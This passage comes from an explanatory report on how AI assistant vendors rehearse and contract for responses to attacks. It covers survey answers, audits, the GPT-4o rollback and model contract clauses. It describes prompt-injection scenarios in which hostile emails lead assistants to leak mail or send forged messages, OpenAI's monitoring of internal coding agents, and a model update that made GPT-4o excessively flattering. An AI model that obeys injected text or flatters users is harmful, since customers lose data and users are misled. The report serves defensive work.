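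The wording also makes some answers hard to interpret. For both technical measures, a company must have run a successful test that included internal deployments, meaning models used by its own staff. A company that had tested its rollback only on the public service could not accurately tick the box, even though customers might care most about that test.

The index covers developers of leading models, so many companies that sell assistants never received the question. Microsoft, for example, is not among the nine companies in the 2026 edition.

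### What the companies answered

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | Four measures, but not the live drill | All five | All five |
| OpenAI | Described rollback and response plans | Described rollback and response plans | Described rollback and response plans |
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Referred to other documents | Referred to other documents |
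| xAI | Rollback and capability restriction | No answer shown | Did not return the survey |
| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | No answer shown | No answer shown |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | No answer shown |

In July 2025 only three of the seven companies in the index returned the survey, according to the Future of Life Institute. In 2026 five of nine did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not respond.

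A company that didn't answer the question about drills may still have held one. Google DeepMind answered other questions in the 2026 survey and may have skipped this one for legal or security reasons. If Z.ai's answer is accurate, between one and nine companies in the index had held a live drill in the previous year.

Z.ai's answers also show roughly when its drill took place. It did not tick the live drill in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence gathered between 24 March and 24 June. It did tick it in the December edition, which used evidence up to 8 November. If both answers were accurate, Z.ai held a drill between the two surveys. The evidence for the 2026 edition ran to 3 June, so a drill in September 2025, for example, would still have fallen within the previous twelve months. That single drill would justify both of the later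 answers, and Z.ai may not have held another.

Z.ai's ticks warrant some caution. In the July 2025 survey, it also selected an option saying its safety framework was published and being implemented. In the same edition, the institute urged it to publish the framework it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A year later, Z.ai answered that it had no official published framework. The company may have misread the earlier question, and one doubtful answer doesn't make the others wrong. But outsiders would find it much harder to catch a mistaken answer about a live drill, because a drill leaves far less public trace than a published document.

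The institute gave Z.ai an overall grade of D− in 2026 but credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". A company can be weak on safety overall and still have a working duty roster. Z.ai could make its claim much more convincing by publishing the drill's date, its scenario and how long staff took.

OpenAI ticked none of the five boxes and wrote a longer answer instead. It said it can roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It also said it has formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, and has added lessons from earlier work to those plans. OpenAI gave no time limit for a rollback and did not mention a full live drill, though it may have held one.

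OpenAI's answer changed little over the three editions of the survey. In July 2025 OpenAI was still developing protocols specific to AI safety incidents, and by December it listed them as part of its formal plans. Its one example of using the controls was the April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update. The rollback was less than a year old when OpenAI answered the first two surveys, but it was 13 months old when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition, so it no longer met the survey's requirement for a test in the past 12 months.

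OpenAI gave more detail about detection in 2026. It uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents by reading their full conversations, reasoning and tool calls. The monitor alerts staff to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or break security policy. A similar monitor could help catch a weaponised assistant, but this one covers only OpenAI's internal agents, and OpenAI did not disclose how quickly anyone responds to an alert.

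### The documents Anthropic cites

In both of its answers, Anthropic referred to its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, included the promise "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." Its three examples were having to pause the training of a model, respond to a security incident involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or deal with severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in models already in use.

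The last of these comes closest to an attack on an assistant, since it includes restricting access in an emergency. An exercise on it might test who can switch off a feature. It might equally involve a user who gets a model to help with a biological weapon, and then nobody would have to find a hostile email or warn the customers who received it. The policy set no frequency for the exercises and did not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

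The promise no longer appears among the governance commitments in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, or in version 3.4, the July 2026 edition. Several neighbouring commitments remain, including a named officer responsible for the policy and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. In its summary of changes, Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and highlights its new safety roadmaps and risk reports, but does not mention the exercises.

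Anthropic may well still hold these exercises. In the introduction to version 3.0, it says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and deal with other obligations in separate documents. But a customer who followed the reference in Anthropic's December 2025 answer would have found a promise of exercises in the policy then in force. By July 2026, the same reference was weaker evidence that the exercises take place, although Anthropic's answer had hardly changed.

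The 2026 answer did add one document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53. According to Anthropic, it covers the company's response to safety incidents and mainly addresses the risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page describes it similarly. Neither summary mentions exercises, though a short summary could easily omit them. A response team set up for those risks could also help during an attack on a customer's assistant, but the framework is about catastrophic risks, which would rarely include the theft of one company's mail.

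Anthropic published more operational detail in October 2024, when it described the safeguards it planned for more capable models. If it could not fix a jailbreak immediately, it would adjust the prompt to reinforce the model's safety limits, and it would have a procedure for passing difficult cases to human reviewers. It also planned to have outside experts simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through the software supply chain. Their stated purpose was to find vulnerabilities, so the simulations would not necessarily measure how fast defenders responded. Anthropic described all of these plans as non-binding.

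In the same update, Anthropic disclosed shortcomings in its own procedures. It had completed a set of model evaluations three days late, and some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It explained why it considered the risk small and what it had changed. A vendor could report a drill the same way, giving the target, the result and the correction, without helping attackers much.

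### What the GPT-4o rollback proved

OpenAI's rollback is stronger evidence than a promise because the company had to use the control on a live product. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too flattering and agreeable. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but other tests looked good and OpenAI went ahead.

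By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later said the full rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

That is twice the 12 hours in the institute's survey. OpenAI may be faster now, and it had less reason to hurry once the new instructions were in place. Still, a day is a long time to wait for a rollback if an attacker is using a tampered release to steal data. Quickly changing the instructions would be a poor substitute in that case, because the tampered software might ignore them.

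The rollback did show some things that a small drill cannot. The previous version was still available and worked with the rest of the product under the full load of ChatGPT's users. Staff were also willing to withdraw a prominent release within days, despite the public embarrassment. A drill with ten test customers doesn't require anyone to make that decision with the company's reputation at stake.

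On the other hand, this was not an attack. OpenAI knew which update had caused the problem, and the older version did not have the same fault, as it would in most prompt-injection attacks. Staff also did not have to revoke stolen credentials or work out which customers had lost data.

Real incidents test only the controls that staff happen to need, and a vendor may go years without having to revoke every connector credential at once. A drill can deliberately create the conditions that require such a step, as the fictional vendor's drills do.

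Drills are also easier to repeat. A single successful rollback shows that a control can work, but little about how reliably it works. The 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 5%, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 clean tests of a repair. After twelve monthly drills under similar conditions without a failure, the lower bound would be about 78%.

### What audits and certificates prove

When customers ask about security, vendors often send an audit report or a certificate. Unlike survey answers, these are based on an outsider's examination of the company's records, though the outsider may not have looked at the assistant at all.

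A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls for protecting its customers' data. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked effectively over a period, typically several months to a year. The company describes its own controls, and the auditor assesses them against general criteria.

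If the fictional vendor lists an annual incident-response exercise as one of its controls, the auditor will probably ask for evidence such as the date, the participants and the notes. A Type 2 report might then record that the auditor inspected this evidence and found no exceptions. This would be good evidence that the exercise took place, but it would not show that the participants made sound decisions. If the control only requires an exercise each year, a badly performed one with complete paperwork can still satisfy it.

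An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a certification body found that a company's system for managing information security meets an international standard. Under the standard, companies should prepare for incidents and learn from them, but they choose the scenarios. The certificate gives the scope of the assessment and its own validity dates, but not the results of any exercise.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, comes closer to requiring a drill. Its established requirements for moderate- and high-impact services include a functional test of incident response at least once a year, so discussion alone is not enough. An independent assessor checks whether the provider meets these requirements. FedRAMP has also been introducing a more automated approval process, so the requirements may depend on which process the provider used. A provider could meet the annual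 testing requirement with a ransomware scenario that doesn't involve an assistant.

Timing can create the same gap even when everyone is careful. Suppose the fictional vendor's audit covers January to December 2025, and the vendor held a ransomware exercise in March 2025. It launches the assistant's message-sending feature in February 2026 and sends customers a clean audit report the following month. The report is recent, independent and accurate, but the feature launched after the audit period, and nobody has rehearsed switching it off.

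The scope may also be narrower than a customer expects. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic named SOC 2 and NIST's catalogue of security controls among the standards it would follow where appropriate, but that passage was about protecting model weights from theft. A company could protect its weights well and still respond slowly when someone turns its assistant against a customer.

Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Under version 2.2, a reviewer could have checked whether the promised exercises took place, but not how well they went, because the review covers only procedure. The governance commitments no longer include that promise, so a reviewer now has less reason to ask about exercises.

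## What customers should require in writing

An audit report on the fictional vendor may be accurate and still leave out the assistant, so a customer has to ask about the assistant separately and get the most important answers into the contract. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, recommends that companies start adding AI incident response to their vendor agreements. Hengesbaugh also observes that few organisations have updated their own response plans for AI, so many customers will be writing such terms for the first time.

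### Answers, promises and evidence

If a vendor says it can revoke a mail connector's credentials within 30 minutes, customers need three documents: a security questionnaire with the salesperson's answer, a contract in which the vendor promises to do it, and a drill log as evidence that staff have done it, for example in 24 minutes. Customers need all three because they can do different things when each turns out to be wrong.

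If a vendor gives a false answer on the questionnaire, the customer may have a claim for misrepresentation, but many contracts have a clause that excludes statements made before signing. The customer can avoid this by attaching the completed questionnaire to the contract. In the contract, the vendor should confirm that its answers are accurate and agree to report any that change.

If the vendor breaks a promise, the customer can claim compensation, usually up to a limit in the contract, and may be able to end the contract early. But the customer first has to discover the broken promise, and few can tell when a vendor began to suspect an attack.

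A vendor might forge its evidence, which may be fraud, but more often the evidence is accurate but too narrow. If a customer relied on a ransomware drill that didn't involve the assistant, that omission does not by itself give the customer a legal claim. The customer can protect itself by negotiating a right to a new test whenever a report proves wrong or omits a feature the customer uses. The law varies between countries, so a lawyer should check the wording.

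### Questions about past drills

A customer should ask about the most recent exercise that involved the assistant:

1. When did it start, and did the staff on duty know about it beforehand?
2. What had the simulated attacker done?
3. Which AI features and connectors did it involve?
4. Who took part, by job title, and did the model provider join in?
5. Which controls did staff operate, and which did they only discuss?
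6. How long did detection, containment and the first customer notice take, and what were the targets?
7. What failed or missed its target?
8. Who corrected each problem, and when?
9. When did you repeat the failed step, and what happened?

A vendor that says only "We test our plan annually" has answered none of these questions. The plan might cover only power cuts, and the test might have been just a conversation. Published terms are often this general. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) commits the company to testing its continuity plan every year, but that plan covers service availability and disaster recovery. OpenAI (2024) promises in its security measures for customers to maintain an incident response plan but doesn't mention rehearsing it. Either company may do more, but a customer couldn't enforce it under these terms.

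The fictional vendor could give a much more useful answer:

> Our last drill began at 3 a.m. on Sunday 8 November, without warning to the staff on duty. It simulated the theft of a credential for the assistant's mail connector. An engineer and a manager took part, using a test customer's account on the live service. The credential stopped working after 190 minutes, against a target of 30, because the engineer's emergency access had expired. On 10 November the head of security authorised a second person to renew access. We repeated the drill on Sunday 29 November, and it took 24 minutes. We have not yet rehearsed customer notices or involved our model provider.

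The result was bad, but the customer has good reason for confidence because the vendor found a serious problem, fixed it and tested the fix under similar conditions. The customer can also see from the answer's last sentence what to ask for next. A vendor that has never held such a drill can still give a usable answer by saying so and offering a date that the customer can put in the contract.

### The event that starts the clock

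A notice clause needs both a trigger and a time limit:

latest notice = date of trigger + time allowed

Suppose the vendor first suspects an attack on day 2 and confirms it on day 9.

| Trigger | 24 hours allowed | 72 hours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| Confirmation | Day 10 | Day 12 |

Suppose an attack takes place on day 1, and the vendor suspects it on day 2 and confirms it on day 9. A contract that requires notice within 24 hours of suspicion would give the customer notice by day 3, while one that requires notice within 72 hours of confirmation could delay it until day 12. If the customer keeps mail logs for ten days, the relevant records would expire a day before the later notice. Seven of the nine days' difference come from the trigger and two from the time limit, so a customer that can win only one concession should ask for the earlier trigger.

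Microsoft's promise is closer to a confirmation clause. According to its *Security incident management overview*, Microsoft notifies affected customers within 72 hours of officially declaring an incident. For its support and consulting services, it likewise starts the notification process when it declares a breach. Microsoft may often act much sooner, but the days it spends investigating before the declaration don't count towards the 72 hours.

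Vendors can reasonably object that "suspicion" is vague and that they see many odd alerts every day. The contract can instead require "reasonable grounds to suspect" an attack and give examples, such as an outside report that the vendor has reproduced, a log showing that the customer's assistant read a known hostile email, or an unexplained use of a connector credential. All three leave a timestamp that the customer can check later.

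### What counts as an incident

A short deadline is of little use if the attack doesn't meet the contract's definition of an incident. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* applies to breaches of Google's own security that affect data on systems Google controls, and Anthropic uses a similar definition. Prompt injection doesn't clearly fit these definitions because the assistant uses permissions it legitimately holds, so a vendor could argue that nobody breached its security. That argument might fail in court, but the customer could still have to dispute it during an attack.

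In its customer addendum, OpenAI (2025) promises notice only of incidents involving personal data, as Anthropic does. The theft of a product design that names nobody might not qualify, unless another part of the contract covers it. Salesforce's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) covers unauthorised disclosure of any customer data, whether or not anyone breached Salesforce's security. But it excludes incidents that the customer or its users cause, and an employee who asks an assistant to summarise an inbox containing a hostile email does, in a sense, trigger the attack. It also excludes other companies' applications, such as Drift.

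| Company | Deadline for notice | Events covered | New subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 72 hours after it declares an incident | Breach of security involving loss, disclosure or modification of customer data | For AI suppliers, 30 days' notice and a temporary right to disable them |
| Google | Promptly and without undue delay | Breach of Google's security affecting customer data | General consent, with an opportunity to object |
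| OpenAI | Without undue delay | Breach of security affecting personal data | 30 days to object; either side may leave if they find no solution |
| Anthropic | 48 hours after becoming aware | Breach of Anthropic's security affecting personal data | 15 days to object on privacy or security grounds |
| Salesforce | Without undue delay | Loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of customer data, unless the customer or its users caused it | 30 days to object; customer may leave if Salesforce offers no alternative within 60 days |

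These terms change often, so customers should check which edition applies to them. Microsoft (2026), for example, issued a new edition of its addendum in November.

None of these definitions clearly covers an assistant that sends a forged message or gives a false answer without exposing or changing stored data. Public vulnerability notices may not fill the gap either. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks and other flaws in model behaviour, which it handles through separate channels. A better clause would define an incident by what the attacker made the assistant do:

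> The Vendor will notify the Customer's security contact within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect an Incident that affects the Customer. "Incident" includes anything an attacker causes the Assistant to do or say, even if the Assistant uses permissions the Customer granted and whether or not personal data is involved.

Some vendors already demand similar terms when they are the customer. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to report actual or suspected incidents within 48 hours, but OpenAI does not commit to a specific number of hours for notifying its own customers. Microsoft (2024) counts some security vulnerabilities as data incidents in its rules for suppliers, even if nobody has exploited them. It also lists the evidence it expects for each requirement and makes suppliers confirm compliance every year.

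A customer can ask a vendor to accept the same terms that the vendor imposes on its own suppliers. This makes it harder for the vendor to call the terms unworkable, although a supplier with five large clients can write individual notices more easily than a vendor with thousands of customers.

### Separate clocks for separate tasks

If a contract sets only one deadline for "responding", the vendor can meet it with an automatic reply. The contract should set six deadlines that vary with severity. An incident is critical if an attacker may still be able to read, change or send the customer's data. It is high if hostile text or a stolen credential has reached the customer but there is no sign of further harm. A flaw that nobody appears to have used is moderate. The times below are suggestions, not an industry standard.

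| Clock | Starts when | Critical | High | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A customer's report reaches the security contact | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 working day |
| Containment | The vendor has grounds to suspect an attack, or reproduces the flaw | 2 hours | 12 hours | 7 days |
| First notice | Same event as containment | 24 hours | 48 hours | With the repair, or after 90 days if sooner |
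| Updates | The vendor sends the first notice | Daily until containment, then weekly | Weekly | When the facts change |
| Tested repair | Same event as containment | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Final report | The vendor contains the attack | 30 days | 30 days | Combined with the notice |

The two-hour containment limit is slightly longer than the 110 minutes the fictional vendor once needed in the worst case, but its 190-minute night drill would have missed it. Customers should compare any proposed limit with the vendor's slowest recent drill, because a promise of 15 minutes means little if the vendor has never achieved it.

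The vendor can meet the repair deadline either with a tested repair or by keeping the affected feature disabled. OpenAI offers its suppliers a similar choice. They must repair critical and high-severity vulnerabilities that affect OpenAI's data within 60 days, or promptly explain the remaining risk and how they are limiting it.

The final report is due 30 days after containment, rather than after the repair, so that a slow repair doesn't delay the explanation. The vendor can add the results of the repair later. The vendor should set the first severity rating, but the customer should be able to raise it, because only the customer knows what its files contain. These deadlines apply in addition to any legal ones.

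Vendors also argue that uniform deadlines encourage careless notices. This can happen if the first notice has to be complete, because staff with an hour left will fill the gaps with guesses. Google's terms avoid the problem by letting the first notice contain whatever is known at the time, with further details to follow. Both Google and Anthropic also specify that a notice is not an admission of fault. Customers should accept that condition, since it costs them little and gives the vendor's lawyers less reason to delay. The notice clause could continue:

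> The first notice may be incomplete, but it must separate confirmed facts from suspicions and give the time of the next update. It is not an admission of fault. The Vendor does not breach this contract by promptly correcting an honest mistake.

### Drill results that don't help attackers

A clause on drills should require the vendor to operate real controls and share the results:

> The Vendor will rehearse its response to an attack on the Assistant at least every six months, and before releasing a feature that lets the Assistant send or change data in a new way. Each rehearsal will use the controls the Vendor would use in a real attack. Within 30 days of each rehearsal, the Vendor will give the Customer a summary of the date, scenario, controls, times, failures, corrections and retests. The Vendor may leave out details that would help an attacker but will let the Customer inspect them in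 confidence.

The fictional vendor holds drills every month, but the clause sets a lower minimum so that one postponed drill isn't a breach of contract.

Vendors may object that exercise reports help attackers, and sometimes they are right. Anyone who learned that a vendor needed 190 minutes to revoke a credential at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would know when to attack. That information is much less useful to an attacker once the vendor has fixed the problem and repeated the drill. The vendor could therefore tell customers at once that a drill missed its target and give the reason after the retest. It never needs to publish alert thresholds, the names of staff on duty or unfixed flaws.

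Anthropic and OpenAI already offer customers summaries of their penetration tests on request, and OpenAI's include whether it has fixed the problems. A summary of a drill would usually reveal less about how to break in than these do, because it mostly covers how fast staff reacted. A customer's security staff could read the full report on a shared screen under a confidentiality agreement, without keeping a copy.

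Individual inspections would take too much of the vendor's time, though. If each of its 2,000 customers observed a separate two-hour drill, the vendor would spend 4,000 hours on them, roughly two years of work for one person. In a pooled exercise, customers would choose perhaps ten observers to watch one drill and report to everybody, so small customers would get the same evidence as large ones.

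EU law already provides for inspection and pooled testing in finance. Under Article 30 of DORA, a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function must give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also require the provider to test its contingency plans and cooperate in the firm's threat-led tests. The two sides can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other clients, and DORA allows several firms to test one provider together. Article 30 doesn't mention AI assistants or set a deadline in hours for incident notices, so even a bank would need most of the clauses proposed here.

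### Logs and the customer's own off switch

Customers need records they can search and controls they can use without waiting for a support team. Hengesbaugh lists the evidence that is easily lost in an AI incident: prompts, outputs, session context, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls. A clause could set different retention periods for the more and less sensitive records:

> The Vendor will keep session identities, document names, tool calls and model versions for 12 months, and the text of prompts, outputs and retrieved content for 30 days. When it suspects an Incident, or when the Customer asks, it will preserve all records of the affected sessions, including the Assistant's memory, until the Customer releases them. It will give the Customer a searchable copy within 24 hours.

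OpenAI requires suppliers to provide audit logs on request and to keep intrusion-detection logs for at least a year. In its customer addendum, it promises reasonable assistance after a breach but gives customers no equivalent right to logs. A vendor will need to remove other customers' data from any logs it hands over, which is easier if it stores each customer's records separately.

The second clause covers shutdown:

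> The Customer may disable the Assistant, any connector or any tool for its own users at any time, without the Vendor's help. The change will take effect within 15 minutes, including in open sessions. The Vendor may disable the same features for all customers if it suspects an attack, and will tell the Customer within one hour of doing so.

Under the clause, each customer controls only its own users, and only the vendor can switch something off for everybody. That should answer a vendor who objects that one customer can't direct a shared service. The harder problem is technical, since some products, such as Asana's connector, can't disable one tool without disabling the rest. Customers of these products should get a date by which the vendor will add that control, or accept that they will have to disconnect the whole product during an attack.

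Containing an attack could be expensive. Mayer Brown's *Responding to AI Incidents* warns that it may be hard to do without disabling functions that the business needs. Before signing, the customer should work out who would do the assistant's work if it were disabled for a day, and whether they could still do it.

The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI, last updated in March 2025, offer some official wording. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, both voluntary. Because they follow the requirements of the AI Act, which include logging and human oversight, they are more useful for clauses on those two subjects than on drill results. They leave liability to the main contract, so a public buyer would still have to negotiate remedies.

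### Model providers and other subcontractors

If the fictional vendor builds its assistant on a model from Anthropic, the vendor's 24 hours may not start until Anthropic has taken its full 48 hours, so the customer may wait three days. If the model provider promises only to act "without undue delay", nobody can calculate the maximum wait.

The vendor can do little to shorten this, because it is itself a small customer of the model provider. It can at least disclose the deadline. CoSAI advises organisations to set disclosure windows for supply-chain compromises of language models in advance, as part of their preparation. The clause could read:

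> The Vendor will list every company that supplies the Assistant's model or handles the Customer's data, and each company's deadline for reporting a suspected Incident to the Vendor. The Vendor will give the Customer 30 days' notice before adding a company to the list and let the Customer disable any features that depend on that company. The Vendor is responsible for these companies' failures as if they were its own.

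The last sentence is close to current practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce all accept responsibility for their subcontractors, subject to the liability limits in their contracts.

Microsoft now gives 30 days' notice of new AI subcontractors, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). It used to give six months' notice of most new subcontractors, and still does for those that don't support AI functions. Customers can disable a new AI subcontractor until at least six months after the notice. They can also cancel the affected subscription without penalty, but PPC Land points out that this could mean giving up all of Microsoft 365, including email. Thirty days is reasonable for a fast-changing technology if the customer can switch the new subcontractor off, but much less so if the only alternative is to leave.

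A vendor may also have to drop a subcontractor in an emergency. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties* describes how OpenAI removed the analytics company Mixpanel from its production services after a breach there, then stopped using it altogether. Dropping a model supplier would be harder than dropping an analytics tool because an assistant can't run without a model, so the customer should ask whether the vendor has a second model ready and when it last practiced switching to that model.

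### Cooperation and remedies

After the first notice, the customer will have questions that only the vendor can answer:

> The Vendor will name a technical contact in its first notice, answer the Customer's questions within one working day and supply the facts the Customer needs for reports to authorities, at no extra charge. Its final report will give the cause, the times of the first alert and of containment, any gaps in the records and the results of tests on the repair.

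DORA similarly requires companies that supply technology to financial firms to help with an incident related to their service, either at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. OpenAI's terms for its own suppliers (2023) go further. After a breach, the supplier must investigate the cause and give OpenAI a written report with a plan for correcting the problems. OpenAI may also act to stop unauthorised use of its data.

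Customers' audit rights after an incident vary more than vendors' promises of help. Anthropic doesn't charge for its own costs when a customer audits it in response to a breach. Salesforce allows an on-site audit after notifying a customer of an incident. It normally asks for three weeks' notice but will try to accept less in an emergency. OpenAI limits audits to one a year, at the customer's expense, and its addendum makes no exception for incidents. Logs may expire before an audit begins, so the duty to preserve records matters more than the date of the audit.

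The remedies should give the vendor a reason to act quickly without giving it a reason to hide problems:

> The Vendor will credit the Customer with 10% of the month's fee for each day it is late with containment or a first notice, up to the whole fee. The Customer may leave without penalty and recover prepaid fees if the Vendor misses two such deadlines in 12 months or knowingly misreports a drill. Precautionary shutdowns totalling up to 24 hours a month do not count as downtime.

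Suppose each customer pays $4,000 a month and the vendor is five days late in warning the 140 customers that received the hostile email. Each customer gets a $2,000 credit, which may not cover its investigation, but the vendor pays $280,000 in total. The credits are therefore more useful as an incentive than as compensation. The customer needs a separate right to recover its actual losses. OpenAI's terms for suppliers include one, which covers expenses such as legally required notices and call centres if the supplier's breach of the security terms caused the incident.

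The clause penalises the vendor only for lying about a drill's result, not for failing the drill. A penalty for failure would tempt the vendor to hold easy drills on weekday afternoons.

The exemption for shutdowns is needed because many ordinary contracts discourage vendors from disabling a feature when they suspect an attack. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so disabling message-sending for four hours could break it. Customers that want a vendor to act on reasonable suspicion should not penalize it for the resulting downtime.

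### Customers with no bargaining power

A company with 12 employees can't change Microsoft's or Google's terms, and even a large company may not be able to. But small customers can compare vendors' published terms before they buy. A commitment to report an attack within 48 hours is better than one to report it "without undue delay", and a monthly subscription is easier to leave than a three-year contract.

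Customers can also email the nine questions to the vendor and keep the reply. A vendor that won't change its contract may still answer them, and other customers may be asking the same things. A trade association, reseller or insurer could ask on behalf of hundreds of small companies and request one summary for all of them. If the vendor refuses to answer, the customer can keep its most sensitive data out of the assistant.

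Some protections are free but have to be set up before an attack. Microsoft sends incident notices to a customer's designated administrators, so a notice may go unread if the only address on file belongs to someone who has left the company. Google sends them to an address the customer chooses. OpenAI and Salesforce let customers subscribe to notices about new subcontractors. Google also publishes a list of the services its audits cover, so customers can check whether the assistant they use is included.

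The most effective step is usually to limit what the assistant can reach. Suppose the 12-person company has 40,000 files but uses the assistant only for proposals, which are in a folder of 2,000. If it connects just that folder, a compromised session can reach only 5% of the files, however slowly the vendor responds. The company can also leave payroll and legal mail unconnected, turn off sending to outside addresses and remove connectors that nobody has used for a month. The assistant will answer fewer questions with these limits, so the company should remove first the connectors it would miss least.

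Finally, the company can hold its own drill. An administrator disconnects the assistant from the company's mail, then asks it to summarise a message that arrived that morning. If the assistant still can, the administrator can report the problem to the vendor before an attack happens. The test takes about 15 minutes, and the administrator should write down the steps so that a colleague can follow them when the administrator is on holiday.
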